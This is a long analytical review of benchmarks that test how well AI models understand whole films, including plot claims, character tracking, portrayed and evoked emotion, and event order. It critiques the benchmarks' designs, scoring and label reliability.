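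In *Tight Spot*, for example, Pete Tinelli rides in a taxi with two other men, and someone later shoots him on the steps of a church. The model has to judge a true claim that he was shot and a false claim that he was poisoned. The dialogue reveals that a gang murdered him but not how, so a viewer has to recognise the man on the steps as the man in the taxi. With frames and subtitles, the model found no evidence for either method and rejected both claims. When it had only the frames, it accepted the claim that he was poisoned and cited a conversation about it, although it had no sound or subtitles.

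A model can also fail on a pair of claims even when it identifies the events correctly. In Alfred Hitchcock's *Sabotage* (1936), one bomb explodes on a bus and a second in a cinema. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified both explosions from the frames and subtitles, but it counted an earlier attack on a power station as the first incident. It therefore counted the cinema bomb as the third and rejected the true claim that the second bomb exploded in the cinema.

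### The comparison with people

The human score comes from the 24 people who judged the claims from memory. Only one person judged each film, so the results don't show how much viewers differ. Unlike the models, these viewers answered without the subtitles in front of them, which may partly offset the advantage of having watched the film with sound.

Two features of the test may have raised the human score. People saw one claim at a time, but unlike the models, they could remember the other claim in the pair and give the opposite answer. Removing 104 pairs after people commented on the claims may also have helped, because they probably commented most on claims that had confused them. The removals can't explain the whole gap, though, because people would still have scored about 75% on the original 972 pairs if they had failed on all 104.

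### Dialogue, pictures and memory

The next table shows pairwise accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models given different inputs. The synopses come from Wikipedia. Random guessing gives 25%, and the margin of error on each score is at most 3.3 points.

| Input | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | InternVL3-78B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title and year | 45.4% | – | 30.4% | 12.9% |
| Synopsis | 27.9% | – | 30.4% | 26.6% |
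| Frames | 37.9% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 19.2% |
| Subtitles | 58.9% | 48.8% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Frames and subtitles | 63.8% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 43.8% |

Subtitles helped far more than frames, as they did on several of the clip benchmarks. Adding frames to the subtitles raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.9 points, which is just outside the margin of error if the two runs are independent. For other models, the change ranged from a 10.3-point gain to an 11.0-point loss.

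Combining subtitles with frames can help a model judge claims about a film's plot. In *Scandal Sheet* (1952), a newspaper editor turns out to be a murderer, and in the final shot a dial showing the paper's circulation reaches 750,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to judge a true claim that sales rose after the revelation and a false claim that they fell. It rejected both claims when it had only subtitles and accepted both when it had only frames. With both inputs, it judged both claims correctly.

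Zaranis and colleagues favoured films with few user reviews on IMDb because models would be less likely to know their plots. Gemini 2.5 Pro has probably memorised many of the plots anyway, since it scored higher from the title and year (45.4%) than from frames. The wording of the claims probably didn't give the answers away, because six open-weight models scored only 12.9–30.4% in the same test. Gemini 2.5 Pro may still be better than those models at judging which claim is more plausible, and a test without the title would show how much this adds to its score.

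Surprisingly, the model did much worse with a plot synopsis than with only the title. Zaranis and colleagues conclude that synopses contain little useful information for this task. Another explanation is that a synopsis leaves out most of the events in the claims, and the model rejects any claim the synopsis doesn't confirm.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, supports this second explanation. Zaranis and colleagues reported there that the model scored 61.8% on single claims and 25.5% on pairs when it had the synopsis. By the formula above, it gave the same answer to both claims in about 73% of pairs, compared with 45% when it had only the title. The synopsis seems to have stopped the model from using what it remembered. Another model, LLaVA-Video-72B, did better with a synopsis (38.7%) than with a title (17.1%), so the synopses contain useful information.

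### Giving the model the right frames

If frames add so little, either the pictures don't matter much to these claims or the models fail to use them. To find out which, Zaranis and colleagues took about 100 pairs that depend on a single scene, marked the stretch of film that shows the answer, and replaced the evenly spaced frames with frames from that stretch.

| Model | Frames only: whole film | Frames only: relevant part | With subtitles: whole film | With subtitles: relevant part |
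|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6% | 49.4% | 59.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 27.2% | 36.9% | 42.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.6% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 52.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 29.1% | 41.7% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 34.0% | 29.1% | 46.6% | 53.4% |
| InternVL3-78B | 27.2% | 40.8% | 49.5% | 66.0% |

With so few pairs, the margin of error on a single difference is around 13 points, so many of these gains, taken individually, could be due to chance. But 11 of the 12 comparisons went in the same direction, and the average gain with subtitles was 9.7 points. The claims and the subtitles stayed the same, so for some of the pairs they had missed, the models could already do the reasoning but lacked the right evidence.

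This may be because the evidence was missing from the input, or because the model had the right frame and failed to pick it out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's frames were about 44 seconds apart, so a ten-second action would fall between them about three times in four. Qwen3-VL-30B received up to 1,024 frames per film, about five seconds apart, so most scenes must have been in its input. Yet it still gained 9.7 points without subtitles and 11.6 with them when the relevant frames replaced the full set, so missing frames probably don't fully explain the gains. Adding the relevant frames to the full set, instead of replacing it, would separate the two explanations more cleanly.

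This experiment didn't test questions that depend on several scenes, for which evidence is harder to find. One question in *LF-VideoQA* is about how Logan's trust in Wade changes in *Deadpool & Wolverine* (2024). In minute 35, Wade promises that an agency can repair Logan's ruined world. He admits in minute 61 that he isn't sure, and in minute 112 Logan sees the agency decline to do it. A model that finds only one of these scenes can't give a full answer.

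The benchmark also tests an agent, a model that uses software tools to look up subtitles, find clips and ask questions about a chosen stretch of video before answering. Qwen3.6 scored 0.201 out of 1 as an agent and 0.304 when it was given frames and subtitles directly. The agent scored 0.332 when it could search the screenplay, but the same model scored 0.505 when it read the whole screenplay. The agent's searches therefore missed much of what it needed, even when the evidence was in writing.

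### Emotion, cause and time

MF² labels each pair of true and false claims by what it tests. In a pair about emotion from *Meet John Doe* (1941), a man drinking in a bar expresses frustration in the true claim and hope in the false one. In a pair about cause from *Tight Spot*, an official brings a witness's sister to her hotel to persuade the witness to testify in the true claim, and to make her feel safe in the false one. The claims in a pair about time differ on whether the witness decided to testify before or after another character's death.

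The published results for these categories contradict each other. The table gives pairwise scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for people, both taken from the 2025 version by Zaranis and colleagues.

| Type of claim | Share of labels | Frames | Subtitles | Frames and subtitles | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events and people | 57.1% | 35% | 57% | 61% | 83% |
| Cause | 20.5% | 39% | 59% | 58% | 84% |
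| Time | 11.2% | 44% | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Emotion | 10.8% | 41% | 49% | 52% | 90% |

In these figures, emotion is the hardest category for the model and the easiest for people. In the latest version, however, Zaranis and colleagues say that both models and people do well on emotion and worst on time. They also report that models do worst on claims about cause when given only frames, and that subtitles help most with those claims. In the 2025 figures, this is true of claims about events and people instead.

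The two accounts describe similar patterns under different names, so one version may have its labels mixed up. A real change in the model's ability is less likely, because its total score rose only from 60.6% to 63.8%. Until the correct labels are known, MF² is poor evidence on whether models understand feelings better than time or cause.

### NA-VQA: does distance make a question harder?

If models struggle to find evidence, questions should be harder when the evidence is far away. *Narrative Aligned Long Form Video Question Answering* (Jain, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, NA-VQA, to test this. It has 4,442 free-answer questions about 88 films from the LSMDC collection, each 80 to 200 minutes long. Each question comes with an average of 3.9 stretches of film as evidence. It also has a label of short, medium or far for the distance between that evidence and the part of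 the film the question is about.

A model judge gives each answer four scores from 0 to 100, for how well it covers the main points, connects events, uses evidence and reasons. The table shows the average of the four.

| Model | Input | Short | Medium | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written descriptions | 54.8 | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Written descriptions | 44.7 | 53.1 | 56.1 |
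| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 128 frames | 31.8 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| MovieChat-7B | 2,048 frames | 30.2 | 29.7 | 30.0 |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 8 frames | 17.8 | 16.1 | 15.0 |

These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that models consistently fail on questions with far evidence. Only Video-LLaVA-7B does clearly worse as the distance grows, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores almost 13 points higher on far questions than on short ones. Jain and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that there is no clear drop.

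Far questions may be easier for reasons unrelated to following the plot. They may be about broad developments, where a general answer earns partial credit, or about the main storyline, which a model is more likely to remember from training. A blind test and a title-only test would help separate these explanations.

*LF-VideoQA* also gives little sign that questions are harder just because their evidence is further apart in the film. With frames and subtitles, Qwen3.6 scored 0.33 on questions about changes in trust, where the evidence spans an hour on average, and 0.20 on questions about the chain of events behind a belief, where it spans 15 minutes. Full answers to the belief questions need about four separate claims, compared with two or three for the trust questions, so the number of points to connect may matter more than the time between them. But the model also scored 0.20 on questions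 about when characters realise something, and those answers need fewer than two claims.

NA-VQA's results are weaker evidence than those of MF² because NA-VQA used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for most steps. The model described the shots, turned the descriptions into lists of events, and wrote the questions and answers. It then checked the questions, rewrote or discarded the weak ones, and graded the tested models. If it misread a shot, it could easily accept the resulting question later. As the judge, it may also favour answers that resemble its own. The top scorer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, comes from the same family, though it may simply have been the strongest model tested.

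Claude Sonnet 4.5 also didn't receive the films, only another model's descriptions of 32-second clips. Its lead over the small video models doesn't show that text works better than pictures, because frames did better when the answering models were about the same size. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 33.2 from frames, while the text model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 26.7 from descriptions. The results include no human score, so it's unclear how far any of these models is from an attentive viewer.

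Jain and colleagues tried to improve the search for evidence. Their system, Video-NaRA, groups clips into storylines, picks the 20 clips most relevant to a question and gives frames from those clips to the model that answers it. This raised the average score of a specially trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 33.8 to 35.7. The gain is much smaller than most of those in the MF² experiment, where people chose the relevant part of the film, although the two benchmarks are scored differently.

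### Keeping track of who is who

Finding the right scene doesn't help much if a model can't recognise the people in it, as with Pete Tinelli on the church steps. *NarrativeTrack* (Ha, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow a person through a clip. It has 1,006 questions about 406 clips, which average 55 seconds. About 28% of the questions are about film clips, and the rest are about other kinds of video.

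Some questions are about whether a person stays, leaves or comes back. Others are about how the person's actions, clothes or surroundings change, for example whether somebody in a red shirt later appears in a white one. The rest require telling apart people who look alike.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.8% and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.4%, compared with 96% for people. GPT-4o scored 72.3%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 57.0%. The open-weight models received only 20 frames per clip while the others received 128, but GPT-4o still scored 71.0% with 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to near chance without the frames, so guessing from the wording doesn't explain these scores.

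The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro needs some caution because the model also helped make the test. A program tracked each person through the clip, and Gemini 2.5 Pro described their actions, clothing and location. The questions and answers were based on those descriptions. Three reviewers unanimously accepted only 70 of a sample of 100 automatically generated questions, mostly because some of the wrong options were too obviously wrong. People then checked the descriptions against the video and corrected the questions. The finished test may still favour Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could be one reason its successor didn't beat it.

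In NarrativeTrack, Ha and colleagues found that models often assume a person is present throughout a clip when the person appears only at the beginning. With a film, a model making the same mistake could place a character at a conversation they missed. The best models do fairly well over 55 seconds, but a film can leave a character out for half an hour and bring them back in different clothes. NarrativeTrack can't show whether a model would still recognise them.

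### What about the newest models?

The papers on MF², NA-VQA, NarrativeTrack and LF-VideoQA contain no scores for Gemini 4, the GPT-6 series or the Claude Fable 5 series, the strongest models of December 2026. LF-VideoQA, published in November 2026, tests only open-weight models. The newest model given whole films on the Classical Hollywood benchmark was Gemini 3 Flash. The 20-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and people on MF² therefore applies to the models of 2025.

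Some results suggest that newer models would do better. In NarrativeTrack, Google's smaller Flash models improved from 60.2% for Gemini 2.0 to 74.3% for 2.5 and 79.3% for 3. GPT-6 Astra, using tools, also beat human volunteers on the hard general video questions in Video-Index. Tools let a model go back and look more closely at part of a video, and closer views of the right scene helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on MF². But those Video-Index questions didn't require following a two-hour story, and the LF-VideoQA agent did worse with tools than without them.

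Researchers could measure progress simply by running the newest models on MF². They would also need to repeat the title-only test, because newer models may remember more of the films.

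## Do the benchmarks test emotion, and whose emotion?

A film benchmark can test three kinds of emotion. Portrayed emotion is what a character feels, evoked emotion is what a viewer feels while watching, and intended emotion is what the film-makers want viewers to feel. Most benchmarks test only one kind, and a model that is good at one may be bad at the others.

In the invented film, Marta smiles when she tells Daniel there was no post, but she feels guilty. To create suspense, the director might keep the stove in view behind Daniel while low strings play. A viewer who has taken Daniel's side may instead feel angry with Marta. The character's emotion is then guilt, the intended emotion is suspense, and the viewer's emotion is anger. A program that only classifies facial expressions would output "happiness", which matches none of these.

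In many scenes the three are more alike. *Corpus Development for Affective Video Indexing* (2012) explains that viewers' emotions come partly from sympathy with the emotions on screen. A model can therefore often use a character's face to guess what viewers feel, without considering the viewers.

### Where the reference answers come from

Annotators usually label portrayed emotion by watching a clip and choosing a label. Recording evoked emotion requires viewers to report their own feelings or researchers to measure viewers' bodily reactions. *Happy Dance, Slow Clap* (2021), a paper about emotion on Twitter, calls these methods of recording evoked emotion complex, expensive and unreliable, and notes that most human-labelled datasets record perceived emotion instead.

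Intended emotion is harder still to establish, because researchers working with an existing film usually have to infer what its makers wanted. *Unlocking the Emotional World of Visual Media* (2023) points out that researchers who record actors can ask about the intention directly, but that audiences often respond to the finished work in more varied ways.

*Learning to Hear by Seeing* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) introduces ArtEmoBenchmark, which has 1,200 four-option questions about film clips with background music. The AI model Qwen2.5-Omni described the pictures, the music and their emotions, GPT-4o turned the descriptions into questions, and five people checked the results. The "intended" emotion is therefore Qwen2.5-Omni's interpretation, which the reviewers found reasonable. Qwen2.5-Omni was also tested on the benchmark, and it may have had an advantage because the questions were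 based on its own descriptions.

Models can also label emotions in place of viewers. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Dynamic Affective Reasoning*, split 15,087 videos, averaging 14.3 seconds, into successive events. For each event, Qwen3-VL chose the emotion a viewer would feel, using three candidates from an earlier dataset of viewers' reactions, and two other models checked its choice. A model tested on these labels gets credit for agreeing with Qwen3-VL, even if viewers would disagree.

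*E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers both portrayed and evoked emotion, but never for the same clip. A face detector helps sort the videos. Those with a clearly visible face get questions about that person's emotion, and the others get questions about the viewer's. Marta's scene would go into the first group, so it would get no questions about what viewers feel. If a model scored differently on the two groups, the gap could also come from the clips rather than the type of emotion.

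On the evoked group, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly answered 67.0% of questions about single videos and 49.5% of questions comparing two videos. Guessing would get about 40% right on either type.

### How disagreement limits the score

Suppose 60% of viewers find a scene frightening and 40% find it funny. A model that answers "frightening" matches a randomly chosen viewer's response 60% of the time, and no other answer does better.

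Using several raters helps, but not as much as one might expect. If five raters vote on the scene, the probability that at least three of them choose "frightening" is

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%.

So even a model that always predicted the majority reaction would score only about 68% on scenes like this. If 90% of viewers agreed, the limit would be 99%.

Benchmark designers can raise the limit by removing clips that people disagree about. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025) excluded controversial samples from *EmoBench-M*, their collection of 13 emotion tests, most of which aren't about film. But this can also remove scenes in which a feeling is mixed, hidden or dependent on the story, and leave those where it is obvious.

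### Reading a face or following a change of feeling

DFEW is a widely used set of short film clips, each with one of seven labels for the emotion on a person's face. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 700 of the clips, 100 per emotion, then repeated the test with the frames in random order.

The scores below are macro-F1. For each emotion, F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses that label with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all the emotions, and a perfect score is 1.

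| Model | Frames in order | Frames shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.601 | 0.578 |
| InternVL-3.0 | 0.504 | 0.499 |
| MAE-DFER (specialist) | 0.565 | 0.480 |
| HiCMAE (specialist) | 0.573 | 0.480 |

Shuffling changed Qwen3-VL's score by two correct answers out of 700. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about two percentage points of accuracy, which is within the margin of error. The specialists, small programs trained to classify facial expressions, lost about 15% of their scores.

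Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the multimodal models treat a clip as a "bag of frames". That fits the results, but the test can't show whether those models can follow a change of feeling, because it has no questions about one. If a clip's label is "anger", one clear frame of an angry face may be enough. A clip that goes from fear to relief has the same frames as one that goes from relief to fear, and only a question about the change would test whether a model can tell them apart. Part of the specialists' loss may also come from their training on natural movement, which shuffling destroys.

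The paper also describes the multimodal models as weaker than the specialists. On DFEW, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat both specialists, even with its frames shuffled. It came second to HiCMAE on MAFW, a similar dataset with eleven emotions.

Some of the feelings in MAFW are hard to read from a face. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 on happiness but only 0.26 on disappointment and 0.09 on helplessness. Models often labelled disappointed people as sad, but rarely labelled sad people as disappointed. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to how rarely words like "disappointment" appear in training data. Scores were indeed higher for emotions whose names are more common in books, and training on equal numbers of examples of each emotion improved results on the rare ones.

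Another reason may be that disappointment depends on an earlier hope, which a short clip may not show. If Daniel looks sad at the end of the film, a viewer who remembers his application knows that he is disappointed.

### LongEmoBench: emotion as part of a story

*LongEmo* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongEmoBench to test models on emotions that develop over time. It has 1,417 questions about scenes averaging 1.3 minutes and 558 about whole episodes or other long videos averaging about 20 minutes.

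The scene questions cover five tasks. One transition question is about a man's feelings before and after he finds a box of his late grandmother's belongings. The reference answer is engagement and annoyance before, and sadness and sensitivity after. The answer to a trajectory question must include every emotional stage in order. In one example, a man is confused by a gift of hockey tickets, then sad because of a painful anniversary, and finally reassured by his friends. A cause question is about why a woman is moved, and the answer is that her friends have contributed money for her trip. Influence questions give a remark or action, and the answer is the feeling it produces.

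| Task | Answer and marking | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting emotion in a scene | Labels, F1 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Transition | Labels before and after, F1 | 57.9% | 38.6% |
| Trajectory | Description, model judge (0–4) | 63.4% | 47.8% |
| Cause | Explanation, model judge (0–3) | 87.6% | 68.2% |
| Influence | Labels, F1 | 58.4% | 40.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are good at working out what triggered a feeling but bad at tracking the feeling itself. The scoring may explain part of the gap. For the label tasks, a model chooses from 26 emotions, and its score is twice the number of labels it shares with the reference, divided by the total number of labels in both. If the reference is "engagement, annoyance" and the model answers "annoyance, confusion", it gets 2 × 1/4, or 50%, although its answer is close. For the cause task, a correct but incomplete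 explanation gets two points out of three, or 67%. Causes may also be easier to identify because sitcom characters tend to say why they are upset.

The episode questions depend more on the story. One is about why Monica, in *Friends*, keeps visiting an unconscious man in hospital. She is competing with Phoebe for his attention, is attracted to him, and feels responsible because her whistle distracted him just before a car hit him. But some episode questions span a long video without involving a story. One is about which food a person enjoys most in a tasting video, and another is about how many times a giant hand startles someone streaming a game. To answer these, a model has to search the whole video, but it can interpret each reaction without knowing what came before.

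The best system on the episode questions was the paper's own agent, LongEmo, at 60.2%, followed by another agent, WorldMM, at 45.5%. LongEmo uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to take notes on each event, including the characters' feelings and the evidence for them, and GPT-6 to plan and write the answers. It can revise a note later, such as when a smile turns out to have hidden disappointment. It also links events to earlier ones that help explain them. Without those links, its score on trajectories fell from 60.6% to 54.4%, which is some evidence that earlier events matter to these questions.

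LongEmoBench seems to contain very little film. The named sources are sitcoms, such as *Friends* and *Modern Family*, along with interviews, reality shows and gameplay. None is a feature film, though one example is an animated story about a woman who gets angry over some cookies and later discovers her mistake.

The paper reports no blind, title-only, subtitles-only or shuffled-frame test. Those controls would be especially useful here because the models' training data probably includes a lot of text about *Friends*. Some questions name the characters, and a model that learned about the episode in training could explain Monica's visits without the video.

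The quality checks are also less reassuring than they look. Two reviewers independently accepted or rejected each question, and agreed on 84.9% of the scene questions and 71.3% of the episode questions. Krippendorff's alpha corrects such figures for chance. It is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(disagreement expected by chance),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The values were 0.133 and 0.118. For the scene questions, the reviewers disagreed 15.1% of the time, and chance alone would have produced about 17.5%. Most of their agreement came from accepting nearly everything. Alpha here measures agreement about whether to keep a question, so it doesn't show how often people would choose the same emotion. But it does mean that a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that an answer is right.

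### What viewers feel

Ze, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Watching Movies Like a Human*, wanted a companion robot to react to a film as a person would. They used a camera to record a screen playing 224 film trailers and took one frame per second, 28,667 in total. Five people labelled each frame with what they themselves felt, choosing from ten options and rating their confidence from 1 to 5.

The label with the highest total confidence became the reference answer. If two raters each chose "tense" with a confidence of 5 and three each chose "neutral" with a confidence of 3, the answer would be "tense", by 10 points to 9, although most raters felt neutral.

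Ze and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen2.5-Omni with more and more context. Macro-F1 is on a scale from 0 to 100 here.

| Input | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 57.66% | 18.95 |
| Three frames, five seconds apart | 61.06% | 23.42 |
| Three frames and up to ten seconds of sound | 61.92% | 25.55 |
| The same, with a summary of earlier events | 63.01% | 25.95 |

The accuracy figures overstate how well the models perform, because more than 40% of the frames in the dataset are neutral. The open-weight model LLaVA-1.6 had an accuracy of 52.55% without training on the dataset, but a macro-F1 of only 8.75, which is consistent with giving nearly the same answer every time. GPT-5.2, also untrained on the dataset and working from one frame, had an accuracy of 56.87% and a macro-F1 of 18.36.

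The summary of earlier events raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. This small gain doesn't show that story matters little to viewers' feelings in general, because the summaries came from the same small model and covered only the trailer, and trailers jump between scenes without telling the whole story. The raters had also seen only the trailer, so their feelings could hardly depend on events much earlier in the film.

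*Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in more detail. In the first dataset, 166 Japanese participants had watched 550 clips of 10 to 20 seconds from horror, comedy, romance and other genres. Each participant rated one or two of 80 emotions on a scale from 0 to 100, so each emotion had four raters. Gemini 2.0 Flash received the same clips with sound and estimated ratings for all 80 emotions.

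To measure how much people agree, Asanuma and colleagues split the four raters of each emotion into two pairs. For a typical clip, the two pairs' ratings had a correlation of 0.313. Gemini's correlation with people's ratings was slightly higher, at 0.374.

But the comparison favours Gemini if its target was the average of all four raters, as the method implies, because that average is less noisy than the average of two. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the four-rater average as 2 × 0.313/(1 + 0.313), or about 0.48. Against only two raters, Gemini's expected correlation would be 0.374 × √(0.313/0.477), or about 0.30, close to the human figure of 0.313. A model that predicted the typical viewer perfectly would reach about √0.477, or 0.69, against all four. These estimates are rough because they treat an average over many clips as a single correlation, but they suggest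 that Gemini predicted a clip's ratings about as well as two people could, and far less well than is possible.

Gemini did worse on a second measure, which checks whether two clips that feel alike to people also feel alike according to the model. This measure depends less on how each rater uses words such as "joy". The correlation was 0.859 between the two halves of the human raters, and 0.558 between Gemini and people.

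The researchers also had a program match the clips in one set of ratings to those in the other, using only the similarities between clips. It matched 16.4% of clips correctly when comparing two halves of the human data, but only 2.4% when comparing people with Gemini. When any clip in the same broad group, such as frightening clips, counted as a match, the figures were 66.2% and 50.5%. Gemini therefore captured the general kind of feeling much better than the differences between similar clips.

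Gemini did best on clips in which one frame is enough to judge the emotion, such as puppies playing or a long-haired woman in a white dress approaching in the dark. One of its worst results was on a clip of a man who kisses a pregnant woman's neck and then repeatedly pushes her against a wall. Viewers reported negative emotions, while Gemini gave high ratings to "romantic" and "sexy".

A second dataset had 2,185 silent clips of about five seconds each. In one, a sledger narrowly misses a car. People mostly felt relief, but Gemini predicted amusement. GPT-4.1 received only six stills per clip, while Gemini received the video, yet their average correlations with people's responses were almost the same, at 0.538 and 0.553. Motion seems to have added little to most of the predictions.

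### Which tests require earlier events?

The table gives the shortest evidence that would usually be enough for each test, judging by its design and sample questions.

| Test | Emotion | Usually enough | Need for earlier events |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFEW | Portrayed | A face in one or a few frames | None |
| Speech test in EmoBench-M | Portrayed | Tone of voice | None |
| ArtEmoBenchmark | Intended | Music and staging | Little |
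| Trailers (Ze and colleagues) | Evoked | The current image and sound | Little |
| Clips (Asanuma and colleagues) | Evoked | One striking image | Sometimes, from seconds before |
| LongEmoBench scenes | Portrayed | Dialogue and expression | Sometimes, from the same scene |
| LongEmoBench episodes | Portrayed | Several scenes, or memory of the series | Often |

The speech test is the clearest example of one that a model can pass using tone of voice. Hu and colleagues report that Qwen2-Audio, which receives no picture, got 71.7% right, almost matching Gemini 3 Pro's 72.1% with sound and picture. Sound was also enough to answer most of CineMME's social questions. In the 2025 figures for MF², by contrast, results with stills came closest to results with subtitles on the claims about emotion, if the claims' labels are correct.

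A film-maker could reply that this is not a weakness, because films convey feeling through expression and music. *Once More, With Feeling* (2024) describes the performance audiences see as the joint work of the actor, director and editor, who all choose what the face shows and when. In a scene from *Saving Private Ryan* discussed in the ArtEmoBenchmark paper, a woman stands in her doorway as uniformed men step out of a black car, while a cello and other strings play slowly. A model that infers sorrow from the music and staging has understood the scene much as the audience does.

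This is a good defence of tests of intended emotion, and of many questions about portrayed emotion, because a model that ignored faces and music would misunderstand most films. But it doesn't cover scenes in which a character hides a feeling, or in which the meaning of an expression depends on what has happened. People judge feelings from the situation as well as the face, and the psychological studies behind LongEmoBench found that viewers can judge a person's feelings even when the face and body are hidden.

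Models also have trouble when the evidence in a single moment conflicts. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested three models on 620 clips in which the words suggest the wrong feeling. The models got 61–69% right with the sound off but only 13–22% with a transcript added, so the words overrode what the models had read correctly from the picture.

Marta's lie is harder than those clips, because her smile matches her words and only the burning of the letter contradicts them. A benchmark could test a model twice on what she feels, once with the scene alone and once with the earlier part of the film included. If the model's answer changed from "happy" to "guilty", the earlier events must have caused the change. The experiment with the James Bond clip used this design on human viewers. The design would also work for evoked emotion, as long as the people who supply the reference answers have watched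 the film from the beginning too.

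## Do the benchmarks test the order of events?

Story order is the order in which events happen in the story's world, and screen order is the order in which the film shows them. The two usually match, but they differ when a film uses a flashback. Suppose an editor recut the film about Marta and Daniel so that it opened with her burning the letter and then went back to the day he told her about the job at sea. A viewer would have to work out that the second scene happens earlier in the story, perhaps by noticing that Daniel is still waiting for a reply.

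Editors choose the order in which events appear on screen. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for cutting videos of about 14 minutes down to about two. In 26.1% of its professional edits, at least one shot is out of its original order. AI systems given the same job rearranged shots in at most 2% of their edits.

A question can test the order in which events happen, the order in which the film shows them, or how the two relate. One sample question in *MMR-V* (2025) offers eleven descriptions of a short film's structure, and the correct one is that it begins with a flashback and then runs in chronological order. The time questions by Bamman and colleagues cover both orders. One is about the order in which four characters are arrested, and its answer is the same for both orders unless the film shows an arrest out of sequence. NA-VQA's labels record only how far apart the evidence lies, not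 which event came first.

### How to score shuffled clips

In a common test, researchers cut a video into clips, shuffle them and have a model put them back in sequence. The correct answer is the order in the original video, so this tests screen order unless the instructions say otherwise. On the recut film, a model that placed Daniel's announcement before the burning would lose marks, even though the announcement happens first in the story.

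The score also depends heavily on how researchers count correct answers. Four clips can go in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so a random guess is exactly right one time in 24. But a model that recognises only the opening, from its title card, and the ending, from its credits, has to guess only the order of the two middle clips, so it gets all four clips in the right order half the time.

Many researchers also give partial credit, for example by counting pairs of clips in the right relative order. Four clips make six pairs, and swapping the middle two gets only one pair wrong. A model that places the first and last clips correctly but guesses the order of the middle two therefore averages 5.5 out of 6 pairs, or 92%.

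| What the model knows | Exact order | Clips in the right position | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 25% | 50% |
| The opening and the ending | 50% | 75% | 92% |

A score of 92% looks like a good grasp of the plot, but this model knows nothing about the middle of the film.

*AgenticVBench* (2026) uses a much harsher formula. In one task, a model puts 7 to 20 shuffled clips from sources such as commercials and AI-generated films back in order. The score multiplies three measures: how close the clips are to their correct places, how many are in the right relative order, and how many of the original transitions from one clip to the next survive. For example, with only four clips, swapping the middle two would break all three transitions and make the score zero.

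### Shuffled frames barely lower most scores

Researchers can check whether a benchmark depends on order by shuffling the frames. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Happens When* on nine video benchmarks, using two sizes of the open-weight model LLaVA-OneVision. Both sizes kept over 82% of their accuracy on every benchmark. In the larger Video-Index audit, Song and colleagues found that models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy.

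Accuracy fell by less than 5% or rose slightly on six of the eight benchmarks for which Ahn and colleagues give exact figures. It fell most, by 14–17%, on TempCompass and TVBench, which were designed specifically to test time.

"Accuracy kept" also understates the loss, because it includes correct guesses. The smaller model scored 45.3% on TVBench and kept 83.7% of that, or 37.9%. If guessing would score 25%, the model's margin over chance fell from 20.3 points to 12.9, a loss of more than a third.

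A small drop in accuracy after shuffling the frames also doesn't prove that a question has nothing to do with order. Shuffled frames often still reveal the order, since ashes come after a fire and a wet coat comes after rain. A model could infer the sequence from such clues and answer correctly, or it could answer without using the sequence by relying on what usually happens.

### Models often give the usual order

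To separate these explanations, Ahn and colleagues used instructional videos with three to six steps. They gave three models a list of the steps and asked for the order in which the video showed them. Then they rearranged the steps in the video and asked again.

In one video, somebody arranges stones around pine needles, lights the needles and ends up with ashes. GPT-4o got the order right, but it gave the same answer when the first and last steps were swapped so that the ashes came first.

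On one of two collections of videos, GPT-4o's exact accuracy fell from 40.8% to 2.1% when the steps were out of their usual order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also fell below 3%. When a model got a video right in the original order but wrong in the new one, it gave the same answer both times in 78–93% of cases.

Assuming that events happen in their usual order is a problem with films because stories often depend on something unexpected. A model that assumes people apply for a job before they get an offer will usually be right, but it will be wrong about a film in which an employer offers a man the job first and he fills in the application form afterwards to hide the favour.

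### Direct tests of order

Three benchmarks from 2025 test the order of events directly. One of them, VECTOR, by Ahn and colleagues, joins unrelated clips of single actions, such as swimming and eating spaghetti, so the model cannot guess the order from how events usually unfold. The model has to list the actions in the order they appear, choosing from 20 possible actions.

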